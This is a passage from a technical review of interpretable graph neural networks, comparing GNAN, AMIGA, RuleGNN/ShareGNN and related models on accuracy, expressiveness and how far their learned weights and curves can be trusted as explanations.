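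To work out a prediction by hand, a chemist would take each atom in turn, look up the cells for all the atoms around it, and average the cells at each distance. The score is the sum of these averages over the whole molecule plus a bias of −5.6672, so it is positive only if the averages sum to more than 5.6672.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues read positive cells as evidence that a molecule is mutagenic, but the sign may be wrong. *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) states that label 1 in this dataset means non-mutagenic. If the GNAN team used the labels unchanged, the published reading is reversed. That would explain why nitrogen counts against mutagenicity in GNAN's published curves but is among the strongest signs of it in the additive model that Reddy, Saketh and Chandran present in *Interpretable and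 Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*. The two models may instead have learned different things. Even an exact account of the score can mislead a reader who is wrong about what a high score means.

### Accuracy

In the original tests, GNAN was the best or second-best model on 9 of 13 tasks. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest that some real graph problems are simpler than researchers assumed, because even linear GNNs do well on them.

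Other groups have found a larger gap. Reddy et al. and Álvarez-Rodríguez et al. both retrained GNAN as a baseline for their own additive models. Vlas (2026) did not propose a competing model in the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification*, but tested GNAN without tuning its original settings. The tests used DBLP, a graph of researchers and their fields, and PCG, a graph of proteins.

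| Tested by | Dataset and measure | GNAN | Best ordinary GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | PubMed, accuracy | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | Mutagenicity, accuracy | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Bechler-Speicher and colleagues | NCI1, accuracy | 76.9% | 80.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues | Mutagenicity, accuracy | 66.6% | 75.7% |
| Reddy and colleagues | NCI1, accuracy | 50.9% | 68.2% |
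| Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | Mutagenicity, AUC | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | NCI1, AUC | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Vlas | DBLP, average precision | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Vlas | PCG, average precision | 0.16 | 0.21 |

On Mutagenicity, the original comparison probably makes GNAN look better than it should, because the ordinary networks did badly. Their accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 73.1%. GSAT reached 80.6% in tests by Azzolin and colleagues, though they used different splits of the data. According to RDocumentation, 55.3% of the compounds are mutagenic, so always guessing "mutagenic" would achieve that accuracy.

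The results also conflict on QM9, a large set of small molecules. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that GNAN predicted three properties better than every other network they tried. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues found that GNAN had larger errors than all three ordinary GNNs on each of those properties. For the dipole moment, its average error was 0.87 debye, compared with 0.53 for a GIN. GNAN doesn't seem to be an accurate readable model for most of these molecular tasks, though Rudin may be right that some problems have one.

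### What GNAN cannot express

GNAN cannot represent an interaction between two features of a node. Suppose a node's score should be high if exactly one of two features is present and low if both or neither are. No pair of shape functions can do this. The scores for the two "exactly one" cases always add up to the same total as the scores for "both" and "neither", so the first two scores can't both be higher than the other two.

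An atom also cannot change another atom's contribution, except by changing the distances. In two molecules with the same skeleton, an oxygen atom at a given position contributes the same amount whether its neighbour is nitrogen or carbon. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues show a molecule in which GNAN highlights an NO₂ group, but GNAN can only add up the separate contributions of the nitrogen and two oxygens, without any effect from their combination. Muschalik and colleagues, by contrast, found that an ordinary GNN relied on interactions along the NO₂ bonds.

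Averaging over the nodes at each distance also prevents a node's score from reflecting how many neighbours it has. In the two-neighbour example, suppose that ρ is 10 at distance 1 and zero elsewhere, the shape function gives 1 for both A and B, and the bias is −5. The score is 5 with one or two neighbours and −5 with none. These scores implement the rule "at least one neighbour", but GNAN could not learn "at least two". A and B contribute 5 each when both are present, but if B is removed, A's contribution rises to 10 and the prediction stays the same.

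Finally, the only information GNAN uses about a graph's structure is the distances between its nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of two graphs with six nodes. One is a triangular prism, and the other has two groups of three nodes, with each node linked only to the three nodes in the other group. In both graphs, every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance 2, so GNAN gives them the same score, although only the prism contains triangles.

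Some extensions relax the rule of one function per feature. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.mgnan* contains M-GNAN, which can learn one function for a group of features, so features in the same group can interact. People can still inspect a function of two features as a surface, but not a function of ten. Lee and Kim's *FraudGNAM* (2026) adds pairwise feature interactions to an additive model for detecting fraud. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks*, by Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, extends GNAN to sparse time series such as blood tests and lets users group features, which makes the model more flexible but harder to read.

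### What the curves leave undetermined

GNAN multiplies the shape functions by ρ, so doubling every f_k and halving ρ changes all the curves but not the predictions. Multiplying both by −1 also leaves the predictions unchanged but flips all the curves, so a reader who looked at the feature curves without ρ would draw the opposite conclusion about every feature. The chart of products avoids this problem because the changes cancel in each cell.

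A model can also add a constant to one shape function and subtract it from another without changing the total. For elements, this can hide an effect completely. Suppose molecules contain only carbon and nitrogen, and each carbon atom should add 2 and each nitrogen atom −1. The natural solution is a carbon function that is 2 for carbon and 0 otherwise, and a nitrogen function that is −1 for nitrogen and 0 otherwise. But the totals are the same if the carbon function is 2 for carbon and −1 otherwise, and the nitrogen function is zero everywhere. A chemist who saw that flat curve would conclude that nitrogen has no effect.

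Correlated features cause a problem that is harder to solve. If two words always appear together in the training documents, the model can assign the whole effect to either word or divide it between them. Rescaling doesn't change the model's predictions on any possible graph, but these solutions agree only on documents where the words occur together, so choosing a convention for the curves can't settle which solution is right. Reddy and colleagues also list correlations between features as a limitation of their additive model.

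Interpretations of models trained on PubMed, a graph of papers about three types of diabetes, can differ widely. From GNAN's curves, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues concluded that papers on type 1 diabetes seldom mention "children". Reddy and colleagues found that "children" was evidence for type 1, and noted that this fits the medical facts. Each curve may describe its own model correctly, but a curve shows how a word changes the score when the other 499 words stay the same, not how often the word appears in each type of paper.

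Retraining can show which curves are stable. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues estimated 95% confidence intervals for the Mutagenicity distance curve from 200 resampled datasets. Vlas compared distance curves across random seeds. The curve fell steeply with distance and was reproducible on DBLP, where linked researchers tend to share fields, but it was flat and unstable on PCG, where a protein's neighbours are poor predictors of its labels.

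### G-NAMRFF: mixing the graph before the curves

GNAN applies a shape function to each node's feature and then combines the results across the graph. G-NAMRFF, the model of Reddy and colleagues, reverses the order. It first mixes each feature across the graph with a polynomial filter

H = α₀I + α₁L + α₂L² + … + α_R L^R

and then applies the shape function to the mixed value. I is the identity matrix, which keeps each node's own value. L is the normalised Laplacian, I − S, where S is a scaled adjacency matrix much like the Â of a GCN but without self-edges. The network learns the α coefficients. Each shape function is a weighted sum of cosine waves with fixed random frequencies, and only the weights are learned.

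This makes G-NAMRFF much smaller than GNAN. For 100 features, it can have about 10,000 learned parameters, which Reddy and colleagues report is 168 times fewer than GNAN has. It also trained on ogbn-products, a large product graph on which GNAN ran out of memory.

However, the curves are harder to interpret. The input to the "children" curve is a blend of how often the word occurs in a document and in nearby documents. Because the curve is not a straight line, there is no unique way to divide its output among those documents.

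Reddy and colleagues also read each α_h as the weight on nodes h edges away, which is not quite right because L² = I − 2S + S², so α₂ also affects the node itself and its direct neighbours. For example, if α₁ = 2, α₂ = −1 and the rest are zero, the filter is I − S², which has no one-step term even though α₁ is the largest coefficient. A user would need to expand the polynomial before interpreting it.

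### Separating features from structure

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues criticise GNAN's node scores because they mix in other nodes' contributions. In their example, node u's features contribute 1 and its neighbour v's contribute 0. If ρ is 1 at distance 0 and 0.5 at distance 1, u scores 1 and v scores 0.5, all of it from u.

This happens when a node's score counts the contributions it receives. In the three-node path, the received scores are 3.3, 1.5 and 0.1, so node 3 looks slightly positive even though its own features lower the total by 1.45. The importance function in PyTorch Geometric instead assigns each contribution to the node it comes from, as in the table for the path. The criticism therefore applies to one way of reading GNAN, not to the network itself.

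Their alternative, AMIGA, describes each node v by its own features x and by counts c of the small patterns it belongs to, such as triangles. It selects patterns of three to five nodes that are more common in the training graphs than in randomly rewired copies. The score is

s(G) = β₀ + Σᵥ [F(xᵥ) + S(cᵥ) + A(xᵥ)B(cᵥ)]

F is the effect of features, S is the effect of structure, and the product AB is their interaction. F, A, S and B are each sums of shape functions. AMIGA shifts every function so that it averages zero over the training data, with equal weight for each graph. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues proved that this makes the split into three parts unique. The individual curves within each part are still not unique, so the combined effect of correlated features can be divided among them in many ways. AMIGA treats an atom's element as one variable with one value per element, which prevents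 the flat nitrogen curve described above.

For one molecule, features contributed −0.70, structure 0.12 and interactions −2.25. Adding the bias of 0.67 gives a score of −2.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.10 that the molecule is non-mutagenic. Most of the interaction contribution came from three bromine atoms, which contributed −0.64 each because of the pattern they were part of.

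The table shows two artificial tasks on graphs with planted house-shaped subgraphs. In BA-Reg 1 the network predicts the sum of the features inside the houses, and in BA-Reg 2 it predicts the number of houses. The AUC measures how well the node scores distinguish house nodes from other nodes.

| Model | AUC, BA-Reg 1 | AUC, BA-Reg 2 | Average error, BA-Reg 1 | Average error, BA-Reg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
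| GNAN | 0.71 | 0.45 | 372.1 | 8.87 |
| GIN with GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 0.72 | 108.4 | 0.17 |
| AMIGA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 4.2 | 0.01 |

GNAN's low AUC is weak evidence that its explanations are unfaithful. Its predictions were off by almost nine houses on average in BA-Reg 2, so it hadn't learned the task, and a faithful explanation would not necessarily highlight the houses. The tasks also suit AMIGA, which receives counts of small patterns as input.

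On real data, AMIGA beat GNAN on six of eight tasks, but the best ordinary GNN was more accurate than AMIGA on all eight. Like GNAN, AMIGA can't make an atom's contribution depend on its neighbours' features. Its patterns ignore which elements they contain, so a nitrogen atom contributes the same in NO₂ as in NH₂ if its pattern counts are the same.

### A probe for power grids

Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel (2026), in *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation*, used GNAN mainly to find out how far information needs to travel. The task is to estimate the voltage at every connection point of an electricity grid when only some points have sensors. With sensors at 90% of points, GNAN's distance curve declined gradually on a 144-point grid, but on a 248-point grid it gave meaningful weight only to immediate neighbours.

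These curves are weak evidence of what an accurate model needs, because GNAN was less accurate than a graph attention network. On the 144-point grid, GNAN's error in voltage magnitude was 0.025, about 130 times the attention network's 0.00019. When Yaniv and colleagues also let GNAN use the properties of the power lines, its error on the 248-point grid fell from 0.0092 to 0.0080, and the distance curve became almost constant out to 49 steps. The attention network's error on that grid was still lower, at 0.0032.

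## One weight per kind of node pair: RuleGNN and ShareGNN

GNAN learns one function per feature, and an atom's contribution doesn't depend on which elements surround it. RuleGNN and ShareGNN instead learn one weight for each kind of node pair, such as a carbon atom and a nitrogen atom two bonds apart, and use it for every such pair in every graph. Seiffarth (2024) introduced RuleGNN in *Rule Based Learning with Dynamic (Graph) Neural Networks* and argued that its weights are interpretable because each belongs to a specific connection. Seiffarth (2026) developed the idea into ShareGNN in *Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing*.

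### A matrix built for each graph

An ordinary layer stores its weights in a matrix of fixed size. RuleGNN and ShareGNN store theirs in a list, and a rule determines where each weight goes when a graph comes in. For a graph with n nodes, the network builds an n-by-n matrix Θ with one entry for every ordered pair of nodes. To fill in the entry for node v receiving from node w, it looks up the triple

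(label of v, label of w, distance between v and w)

If the triple is on the list, the entry is that triple's weight. Otherwise it is 0, so a user can limit how far messages travel by listing only triples with distances up to, say, 6.

Ethylene has two carbon atoms with two hydrogens each, and every hydrogen is two bonds from the far carbon. Four entries of its matrix therefore have the triple (hydrogen, carbon, 2) and share the same weight. The triple (carbon, hydrogen, 2) has a separate weight, because the effect of a hydrogen on a carbon may differ from the reverse.

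This weight sharing resembles that of convolutional networks for images, where one weight applies to "the pixel directly above" at every position. Seiffarth proved that convolutional and fully connected layers are special cases of rule-based layers in which the rules ignore the input. A graph attention network also gives every edge its own weight, but it computes that weight from the features of the two nodes, so it stores no edge weights that a reader could look up.

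### Weisfeiler-Leman and pattern labels

The simplest label for an atom is its element. Two other kinds of label also describe the node's position in the graph.

Weisfeiler-Leman labels come from the same procedure as the test that GIN is designed to match. Every node starts with a simple label, such as its element. In each round, every node gets a new label that represents its current label and those of all its neighbours. After one round, the label of a carbon in ethylene means "carbon with one carbon and two hydrogen neighbours", while a carbon in ethane gets a different label because it has three hydrogen neighbours. After k rounds, the label describes the node's surroundings up to k edges away. Different structures can still get identical labels, such as a ring of six nodes and two separate rings of three when all nodes start with the same label.

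Pattern labels can detect that difference. For each node, a program counts how many triangles, rings of six or other small patterns include it, and two nodes share a label only if all their counts match. Users can also combine labels, for instance "carbon in one ring of six".

Seiffarth proved that a ShareGNN can distinguish any two graphs whose node label counts differ. With triangle counts as labels, it can therefore separate the triangular prism from the triangle-free six-node graph that GNAN confuses with it. But richer labels make the weights harder to describe. A weight for "carbon and nitrogen, two bonds apart" is easy to understand, but a weight based on two rounds of Weisfeiler-Leman labels applies to a pair of whole neighbourhoods. For molecules, Seiffarth tried 100 combinations of labels and chose the most accurate on validation data, without considering how easy they were to read.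 For NCI1, a set of 4,110 molecules, he chose two rounds of Weisfeiler-Leman labels.

### The encoder and the decoder

A ShareGNN has one or more encoder layers, which pass messages, and a decoder, which pools the nodes into a prediction:

X' = σ(ΘX + B)

z = σ((1/n) P X' + b)

X has one row per node, and B adds a bias to each node according to its label. P has one column per node, which contains the decoder weights for that node's label, one per class. Dividing by n limits the effect of the graph's size.

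A GCN layer computes σ(ÂXW) with a fixed mixing matrix Â and trains only the feature weights W, whereas a ShareGNN trains the mixing matrix Θ. Θ can also link nodes that share no edge, so one layer can carry information across a whole molecule. The formula can include a W as well, but the classification experiments don't need one because every node starts with the single feature 1. Information about elements therefore reaches the network only through the labels. In these experiments the encoder also has no biases, and σ is tanh, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1.

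### Ethylene by hand

Seiffarth illustrates the method with a small rule for hydrocarbons that uses the type of bond instead of the distance. It has six weights.

| Weight | Receiving atom | Sending atom |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | hydrogen | the same hydrogen |
| w₂ | carbon | the same carbon |
| w₃ | hydrogen | carbon, single bond |
| w₄ | carbon | hydrogen, single bond |
| w₅ | carbon | carbon, single bond |
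| w₆ | carbon | carbon, double bond |

In ethylene, let hydrogens 1 and 2 be attached to carbon 5, and hydrogens 3 and 4 to carbon 6. The rule then gives the following matrix, with one row per receiving atom.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | C5 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | w₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | w₃ | 0 |
| H2 | 0 | w₁ | 0 | 0 | w₃ | 0 |
| H3 | 0 | 0 | w₁ | 0 | 0 | w₃ |
| H4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w₁ | 0 | w₃ |
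| C5 | w₄ | w₄ | 0 | 0 | w₂ | w₆ |
| C6 | 0 | 0 | w₄ | w₄ | w₆ | w₂ |

(Both papers print w₅ for the link between the carbons, but the rule gives w₆ because ethylene has a double bond.)

If every input is 1 and there are no biases, each atom's value is the tanh of the sum of its row:

- each hydrogen: tanh(w₁ + w₃)
- each carbon: tanh(w₂ + 2w₄ + w₆)

The decoder multiplies these by its weights for hydrogen and carbon, u_H and u_C, and averages over the six atoms. Before the final tanh, the score for a class is

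[4u_H tanh(w₁ + w₃) + 2u_C tanh(w₂ + 2w₄ + w₆)] / 6 + b

Anyone can check this calculation with a pocket calculator, which is not true of a GCN with hundreds of channels.

### Weights that the data cannot determine

In ethylene, and in every other molecule where each hydrogen's only neighbour is a carbon, w₁ and w₃ occur only as a sum. If the best sum is 0.5, the weights could be 0.3 and 0.2, or 5 and −4.5. Both pairs give the same predictions, but a reader would conclude from the first that carbon slightly raises a hydrogen's value and from the second that it strongly lowers it.

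Adding molecules with hydrogen bonded to nitrogen or oxygen helps only partly. These bonds have their own weights, and the data can determine how much the nitrogen weight differs from the carbon weight. But adding a constant to w₁ and subtracting it from all the neighbour weights still leaves the output unchanged.

Carbon has a similar problem because it normally forms four bonds, counting a double bond as two. Adding t to w₄ and w₅, adding 2t to w₆, and subtracting 4t from w₂ changes the sum for a carbon in ethylene by 2t + 2t − 4t = 0. The sum also stays the same in any other molecule this rule covers, as long as every carbon has four bonds. Cyclopropenylidene, the other molecule in Seiffarth's example, would make the two sets of weights distinguishable because one of its carbons has only two bonds.

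With Weisfeiler-Leman labels, no amount of data can break such ties, because all nodes with the same label have the same number of neighbours. If that number is three, adding t to every weight from a neighbour to these nodes and subtracting 3t from the weight from each node to itself leaves every output unchanged on every possible graph. The ShareGNN for NCI1 uses these labels and includes distance 0, so it has such a tie for every label whose nodes have neighbours.

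The starting values help determine which solution training reaches. In the experiments on real graphs, Seiffarth started every weight at 0.001. If two weights always occur together, as w₁ and w₃ do in ethylene, they get the same adjustment at every step and stay equal. Their equality would then come from the starting values, so getting the same equal weights each time training is repeated would not show that the two connections matter equally.

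Seiffarth also trained a version with random noise added to the inputs, which reached 85.3% on NCI1, compared with 85.4% without noise. Noise breaks the ties because w₁ and w₃ then multiply different numbers. It probably favours small weights, since 5 and −4.5 would amplify the noise much more than 0.3 and 0.2. The weights are then more definite, but the preference for small ones is a convention rather than something learned from the molecules.

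### From a weight to its effect on the output

Even if the weights were unique, tanh would make it impossible to divide the output exactly among node pairs. Suppose w₂ = 0.5, w₄ = 0.1 and w₆ = 0.3, so a carbon in ethylene has the value tanh(1.0) = 0.76. Setting the contributions to zero one at a time has the following effects.

| Contribution set to zero | Carbon's value | Decrease |
|---|---|---|
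| its own (0.5) | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| the other carbon's (0.3) | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| both hydrogens' (0.2) | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The decreases add up to about 0.55, not 0.76, because of the tanh. Without it, the contributions would add up, as in GNAN. A user who wants shares that add up here needs something like Shapley values.

The sign of an encoder weight can also be misleading, as in a GCN, because the weight's effect on the class score depends on the sign of the decoder weight. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all encoder and decoder weights doesn't change any prediction, but it would swap the colours in a picture that shows positive encoder weights in red and negative ones in blue.

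In the two-neighbour example, A and B are the same kind of neighbour, so they share one weight of 10. The weight is also 10 in the version with a bias of −15, where deleting A lowers the output by 0.9866 instead of 0.0067. A drawing that shows weights as arrow thickness would look the same for both networks. To tell whether the prediction depends on A, a reader also needs the bias and the rest of the sum.

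Deletion is more complicated still if v has a Weisfeiler-Leman label. Removing the edge to A changes v's label from that of a node with two neighbours to that of a node with one, so B's message uses a different weight. If no training graph contained such a node, that weight still has its initial value. Setting A's message to zero, which Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish from deletion, leaves the labels unchanged. Anyone calculating a faithfulness score for a ShareGNN would therefore have to state whether the test recomputes the labels.

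### Accuracy

Seiffarth compared RuleGNN with ordinary GNNs and with the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel, an older method that compares graphs by how often each Weisfeiler-Leman label occurs in them. The table shows accuracy in percent. DHFR contains 756 molecules, and IMDB-BINARY contains 1,000 small social networks.

| Dataset | RuleGNN | GIN | Weisfeiler-Leman kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 82.8 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
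| Mutagenicity | 81.5 | 81.9 | 83.8 |
| DHFR | 84.3 | 79.1 | 83.5 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 75.4 | 71.2 | 71.8 |

ShareGNN later reached 85.4% on NCI1 and 83.2% on Mutagenicity, compared with 80.3% and 81.7% for GIN. These networks don't seem to lose accuracy the way GNAN did in independent tests. On DHFR, however, ShareGNN's 80.9% was hardly better than GIN's 80.0% and below the 84.3% reported for RuleGNN.

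The labels may account for much of the advantage. To check this, Seiffarth gave the ordinary networks the same labels as extra input features, and GIN's accuracy on NCI1 fell from 80.0% to 77.3%. That suggests the labels are more useful for choosing weights than as features. But the kernel uses only label counts, and it beat RuleGNN on every set of molecules in the table except DHFR. In a separate test on NCI1, ShareGNN reached 86.1% and the kernel 85.4%, a difference much smaller than the variation between splits of the data. On this dataset, the weights for pairs therefore probably add little to the labels of single nodes.

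The largest gains came on artificial rings, where the class depends on distant nodes. In RingTransfer1, each graph is a ring of 100 nodes, four of them marked 1 to 4, and the class depends on which marked node lies opposite node 1. The other two datasets use rings of 16 numbered nodes. In RingTransfer2, the network must add the numbers in each pair of opposite nodes and decide whether more of the sums are even or odd. In RingTransfer3, the class depends on the nodes 4 and 8 steps from node 0.

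| Dataset | ShareGNN | GIN |
|---|---|---|
| RingTransfer1 | 100.0% | 31.7% |
| RingTransfer2 | 100.0% | 51.2% |
| RingTransfer3 | 99.9% | 26.2% |

GIN did no better than guessing. The comparison favors ShareGNN, though, because Seiffarth gave ShareGNN the relevant distances. For RingTransfer2, the list contained only pairs at distance 8. The results show that users can build expert knowledge into the network and that doing so works when the knowledge is right, but not that ShareGNN can learn which distances matter.

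ZINC, where the task is to predict a number for each molecule, is a harder test. With 12,000 molecules, ShareGNN's average error was 0.107, against 0.163 for GIN and 0.070 for the best network in the comparison. With about 250,000 molecules, the errors were 0.024, 0.088 and 0.020, respectively. The ShareGNN used for ZINC is much less readable than the one for NCI1. It has many parallel sets of weights, called heads, each with its own kind of label. It combines them into 100 channels per node, and a small neural network then makes the prediction. The weights still have names, but a reader can no longer trace a single weight to the output by hand.

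### More weights than anyone can read

RuleGNN's main layer for NCI1 has 2,500,500 learned parameters, one weight for each of the 500 × 500 label pairs at each of 10 distances, plus 500 biases. That is about 600 parameters for every molecule in the dataset. Seiffarth notes that the network never uses many of them because the corresponding combinations don't occur.

ShareGNN discards the unused combinations, which leaves 381,145 encoder weights for NCI1. More than half of these apply to just one node pair in the entire dataset. Such a weight can reflect only one molecule, and if that molecule is in the test set, the weight stays at its starting value of 0.001. Training also stops early, with the best validation accuracy on NCI1 after about six passes through the data on average, so rare weights get few adjustments. A name like "this kind of carbon, that kind of nitrogen, four bonds apart"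 can therefore suggest a general chemical pattern when the weight may be based on a single example.

To test whether the rare weights are needed, Seiffarth trained networks without them. Accuracy stayed relatively stable on NCI1 without the weights that occur fewer than nine times in the dataset, and on IMDB-BINARY without those that occur fewer than about 20 times. In both cases this removed more than 80% of the weights. Accuracy fell faster on NCI109, a similar set of molecules. Removing the frequent weights instead gave worse results, even when more weights remained.

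Pruning seems a sensible default because it makes the network easier to read and removes the weights with the least evidence behind them. But keeping a fifth of 381,145 weights still leaves about 76,000. The tests also don't show which weights the original network relied on, because each pruned network could learn different values for the weights it kept.

Limiting the distance would shorten the list too. With one encoder layer, ShareGNN reached 82.9% on NCI1 using only direct neighbours, and 85.6% using nodes up to 12 edges away. A user who cares more about readability might accept the lower score.

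### Pictures of the largest weights

The evidence that these networks are interpretable is a set of pictures. Seiffarth drew the weights as arrows on example graphs, then drew only the few largest. On DHFR, the largest weights run from the outer atoms to the rings, and some ring atoms seem to matter more than others. Seiffarth leaves open whether this has a chemical meaning.

The pictures of artificial graphs are easier to judge because the right answer is known. For RingTransfer3, the largest weights in both layers involve node 0, from which the relevant distances are measured. The rule had restricted the arrows to distances 8 and 4, but the network learned to emphasize node 0.

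In another test, Seiffarth trained ShareGNNs to count triangles, rings of four to six nodes and two other patterns in graphs. Each ShareGNN had five heads, four for ring sizes and one for node degrees. When a network learned to count just one pattern, the corresponding head was active. When one network learned all six tasks together, no head stood out for any task. The weights had the same names in both cases, but the picture of them was informative only for the networks that learned a single pattern.

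Seiffarth reports no faithfulness score for any of these pictures and doesn't compare weights across training runs, although the accuracies are averages over three runs. The pictures also leave out most of the calculation. A molecule of 30 atoms has 900 entries in its matrix, and a few hundred small weights can easily outweigh the three largest. For example, 300 hidden weights of 0.01 add up to twice as much as three visible weights of 0.5.

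One could run a simple check of sufficiency and necessity by keeping the labels fixed and setting to zero first the weights outside the picture, then only those inside it.

### What a large weight means

A weight can describe a model accurately and still mislead a reader about the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using examples from brain measurements. Suppose channel 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so the weights are 1 and −1. The classifier relies on channel 2, but a surgeon would be wrong to take that channel's large weight as a sign of brain activity there.

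The uninformative channel can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and channel 2 has almost none, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The two channels share noise that channel 2 helps to cancel, which raises the classifier's correlation with the class to 0.92.

The same can happen with pairs of atoms. Suppose the number of carbon–nitrogen pairs in a molecule reflects both a toxic group and the molecule's size, while the number of carbon–carbon pairs reflects only its size. A network could learn a large negative weight for carbon–carbon pairs just to correct for size. The weight would be faithful to the network, but a chemist would be wrong to conclude from it that carbon–carbon bonds protect against toxicity.

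For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which describes how the channels vary together. In their second example, the weights are 1 and 2, the variances are 3.27 and 0.15 if the classes are equally common, and the covariance is −0.30. Multiplying gives 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for channel 2, which correctly shows that only channel 1 differs between the classes. This correction isn't exact for a network with tanh. It also shows which inputs are associated with the prediction, not which ones the model uses to make it.

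### Retraining networks with named parts

Biologists have tested the stability of named parts more thoroughly. In some of their networks, each internal unit represents a gene or a biological pathway, and known biology determines the connections. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) studied P-NET, which uses patients' mutations to predict whether their prostate cancer had spread. The network includes 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and the data covers 1,013 patients.

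They retrained P-NET 50 times with different random starting weights. Its accuracy hardly changed, and many units kept similar importance scores, but a significant number did not. In two of the six layers, the published network's top-ranked unit came second in the retrained networks. A second model, DTox, was much less stable. The correlation between the importance scores of two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of runs produced nearly opposite scores.

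*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* had already linked poor reproducibility to redundancy. It reports that ordinary training gave unstable unit weights when a network had several routes for the same information, which is another form of the tie between A and B.

Importance scores can be stable without reflecting the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn. Some units still got high importance scores, and they were largely the same units each time. Their scores reflected the network's wiring, since units on many paths tend to score highly whatever the data. When the researchers trained P-NET on four different cancers, the correlations between the cancers' importance scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. Correcting for the scores from shuffled labels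 lowered the correlations to between −0.02 and 0.47, so much of the apparent agreement had come from the wiring.

These results show that naming a part of a network doesn't make its value reproducible or meaningful. They don't show that ShareGNN's weights are unstable, because they concern importance scores for units, not shared weights for node pairs. Both tests, retraining and shuffling the labels, would be easy to run on a ShareGNN. Retraining would need random starting weights, because starting every weight at 0.001 hides ties. Shuffling the labels would show whether some triples get large weights only because they occur often. Until someone runs these tests, a ShareGNN weight is best treated as an exact part of one trained model and only tentative evidence about molecules.

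### Weights for relations and for single nodes

Among other networks that tie weights to kinds of connection, Seiffarth singles out relational graph convolutional networks, which share weights among all edges of the same type. These networks need edges that already have types, whereas ShareGNN derives the kinds of node pair from the graph itself. Relational networks also learn a whole matrix for each type, so their weights still mix features, as in a GCN.

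If the graph is always the same, as in a road or pipe network, each weight can belong to one node. *Edge-Wise Graph-Instructed Neural Networks* (Della Santa, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2024) gives every node an outgoing weight and an incoming weight. The weight of an edge is the sender's outgoing weight times the receiver's incoming weight. With one feature per node, a layer for n nodes needs 2n weights plus biases, however many edges there are. In tests on predicting the maximum flow through two artificial networks, the extra incoming weights improved accuracy on one and made results more consistent on the other.

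These weights are not unique either. Doubling every outgoing weight and halving every incoming weight leaves all the products unchanged, so the data can determine the weight of an edge but not the separate weights of the two nodes it joins.

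## One importance value per node: the Tikhonov layer

An edge-wise network can give each node its own weights only if the graph never changes. *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks* (Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi, 2026) also uses one number per node, but a separate network computes these numbers for each new graph. A node's number, q, sets how strongly the node keeps its own features when the Tikhonov layer mixes them with features from the rest of the graph. The paper presents the q values and one learned curve as the model's explanation.

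### The graph Laplacian

The layer is based on the graph Laplacian, which Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012) define in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* as L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. If z contains one value per node, zᵀLz is the sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all edges. It measures how much values differ across edges and is zero when linked nodes have equal values.

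The eigenvectors of L are patterns of values over the nodes, and their eigenvalues act as frequencies. A pattern with a small eigenvalue changes little between neighbours, while one with a large eigenvalue often changes sign between them. Tremblay and colleagues use the normalised version, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which compares values after dividing each by the square root of the node's degree. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2.

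For two nodes joined by an edge, both versions have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The pattern (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0, and the pattern (1, −1) has eigenvalue 2.

Engineers remove noise from measurements x on a graph by using the Laplacian L to find values z that are close to x but vary little across edges. *Graph Signal Denoising Using Regularization by Denoising and Its Parameter Estimation* (2025) gives the standard solution as z = (I + αL)⁻¹x, where the constant α sets the smoothing strength for the whole graph. The Tikhonov layer has a separate setting for each node and also learns what kind of pattern to penalise.

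### The problem the layer solves

The layer multiplies the features by the matrix

R = (p(L) + Q)⁻¹Q

Q has the positive values qᵢ on its diagonal, and p is a learned polynomial that stays between 0 and 1 for all eigenvalues from 0 to 2. For a feature x, the output z = Rx is the unique minimum of

Σᵢ qᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + zᵀp(L)z

Setting the derivative to zero gives (p(L) + Q)z = Qx, and solving for z gives the formula for R.

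The first term penalises changes to a node's own feature, more heavily when qᵢ is large. Tremblay and colleagues prove that zᵢ differs from xᵢ by at most p_max/qᵢ times the length of the vector x, where p_max is the largest value of p on the graph's eigenvalues. If every q is large, R is close to the identity matrix and the graph has little effect on the layer's output. If qᵢ is small, the second term largely determines the node's value.

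The shape of p shows which patterns the second term penalises. An increasing p penalises high frequencies and so pulls linked nodes towards similar values, while a decreasing p pushes them towards different values. A more complicated curve can favour a middle band of frequencies.

### Two nodes by hand

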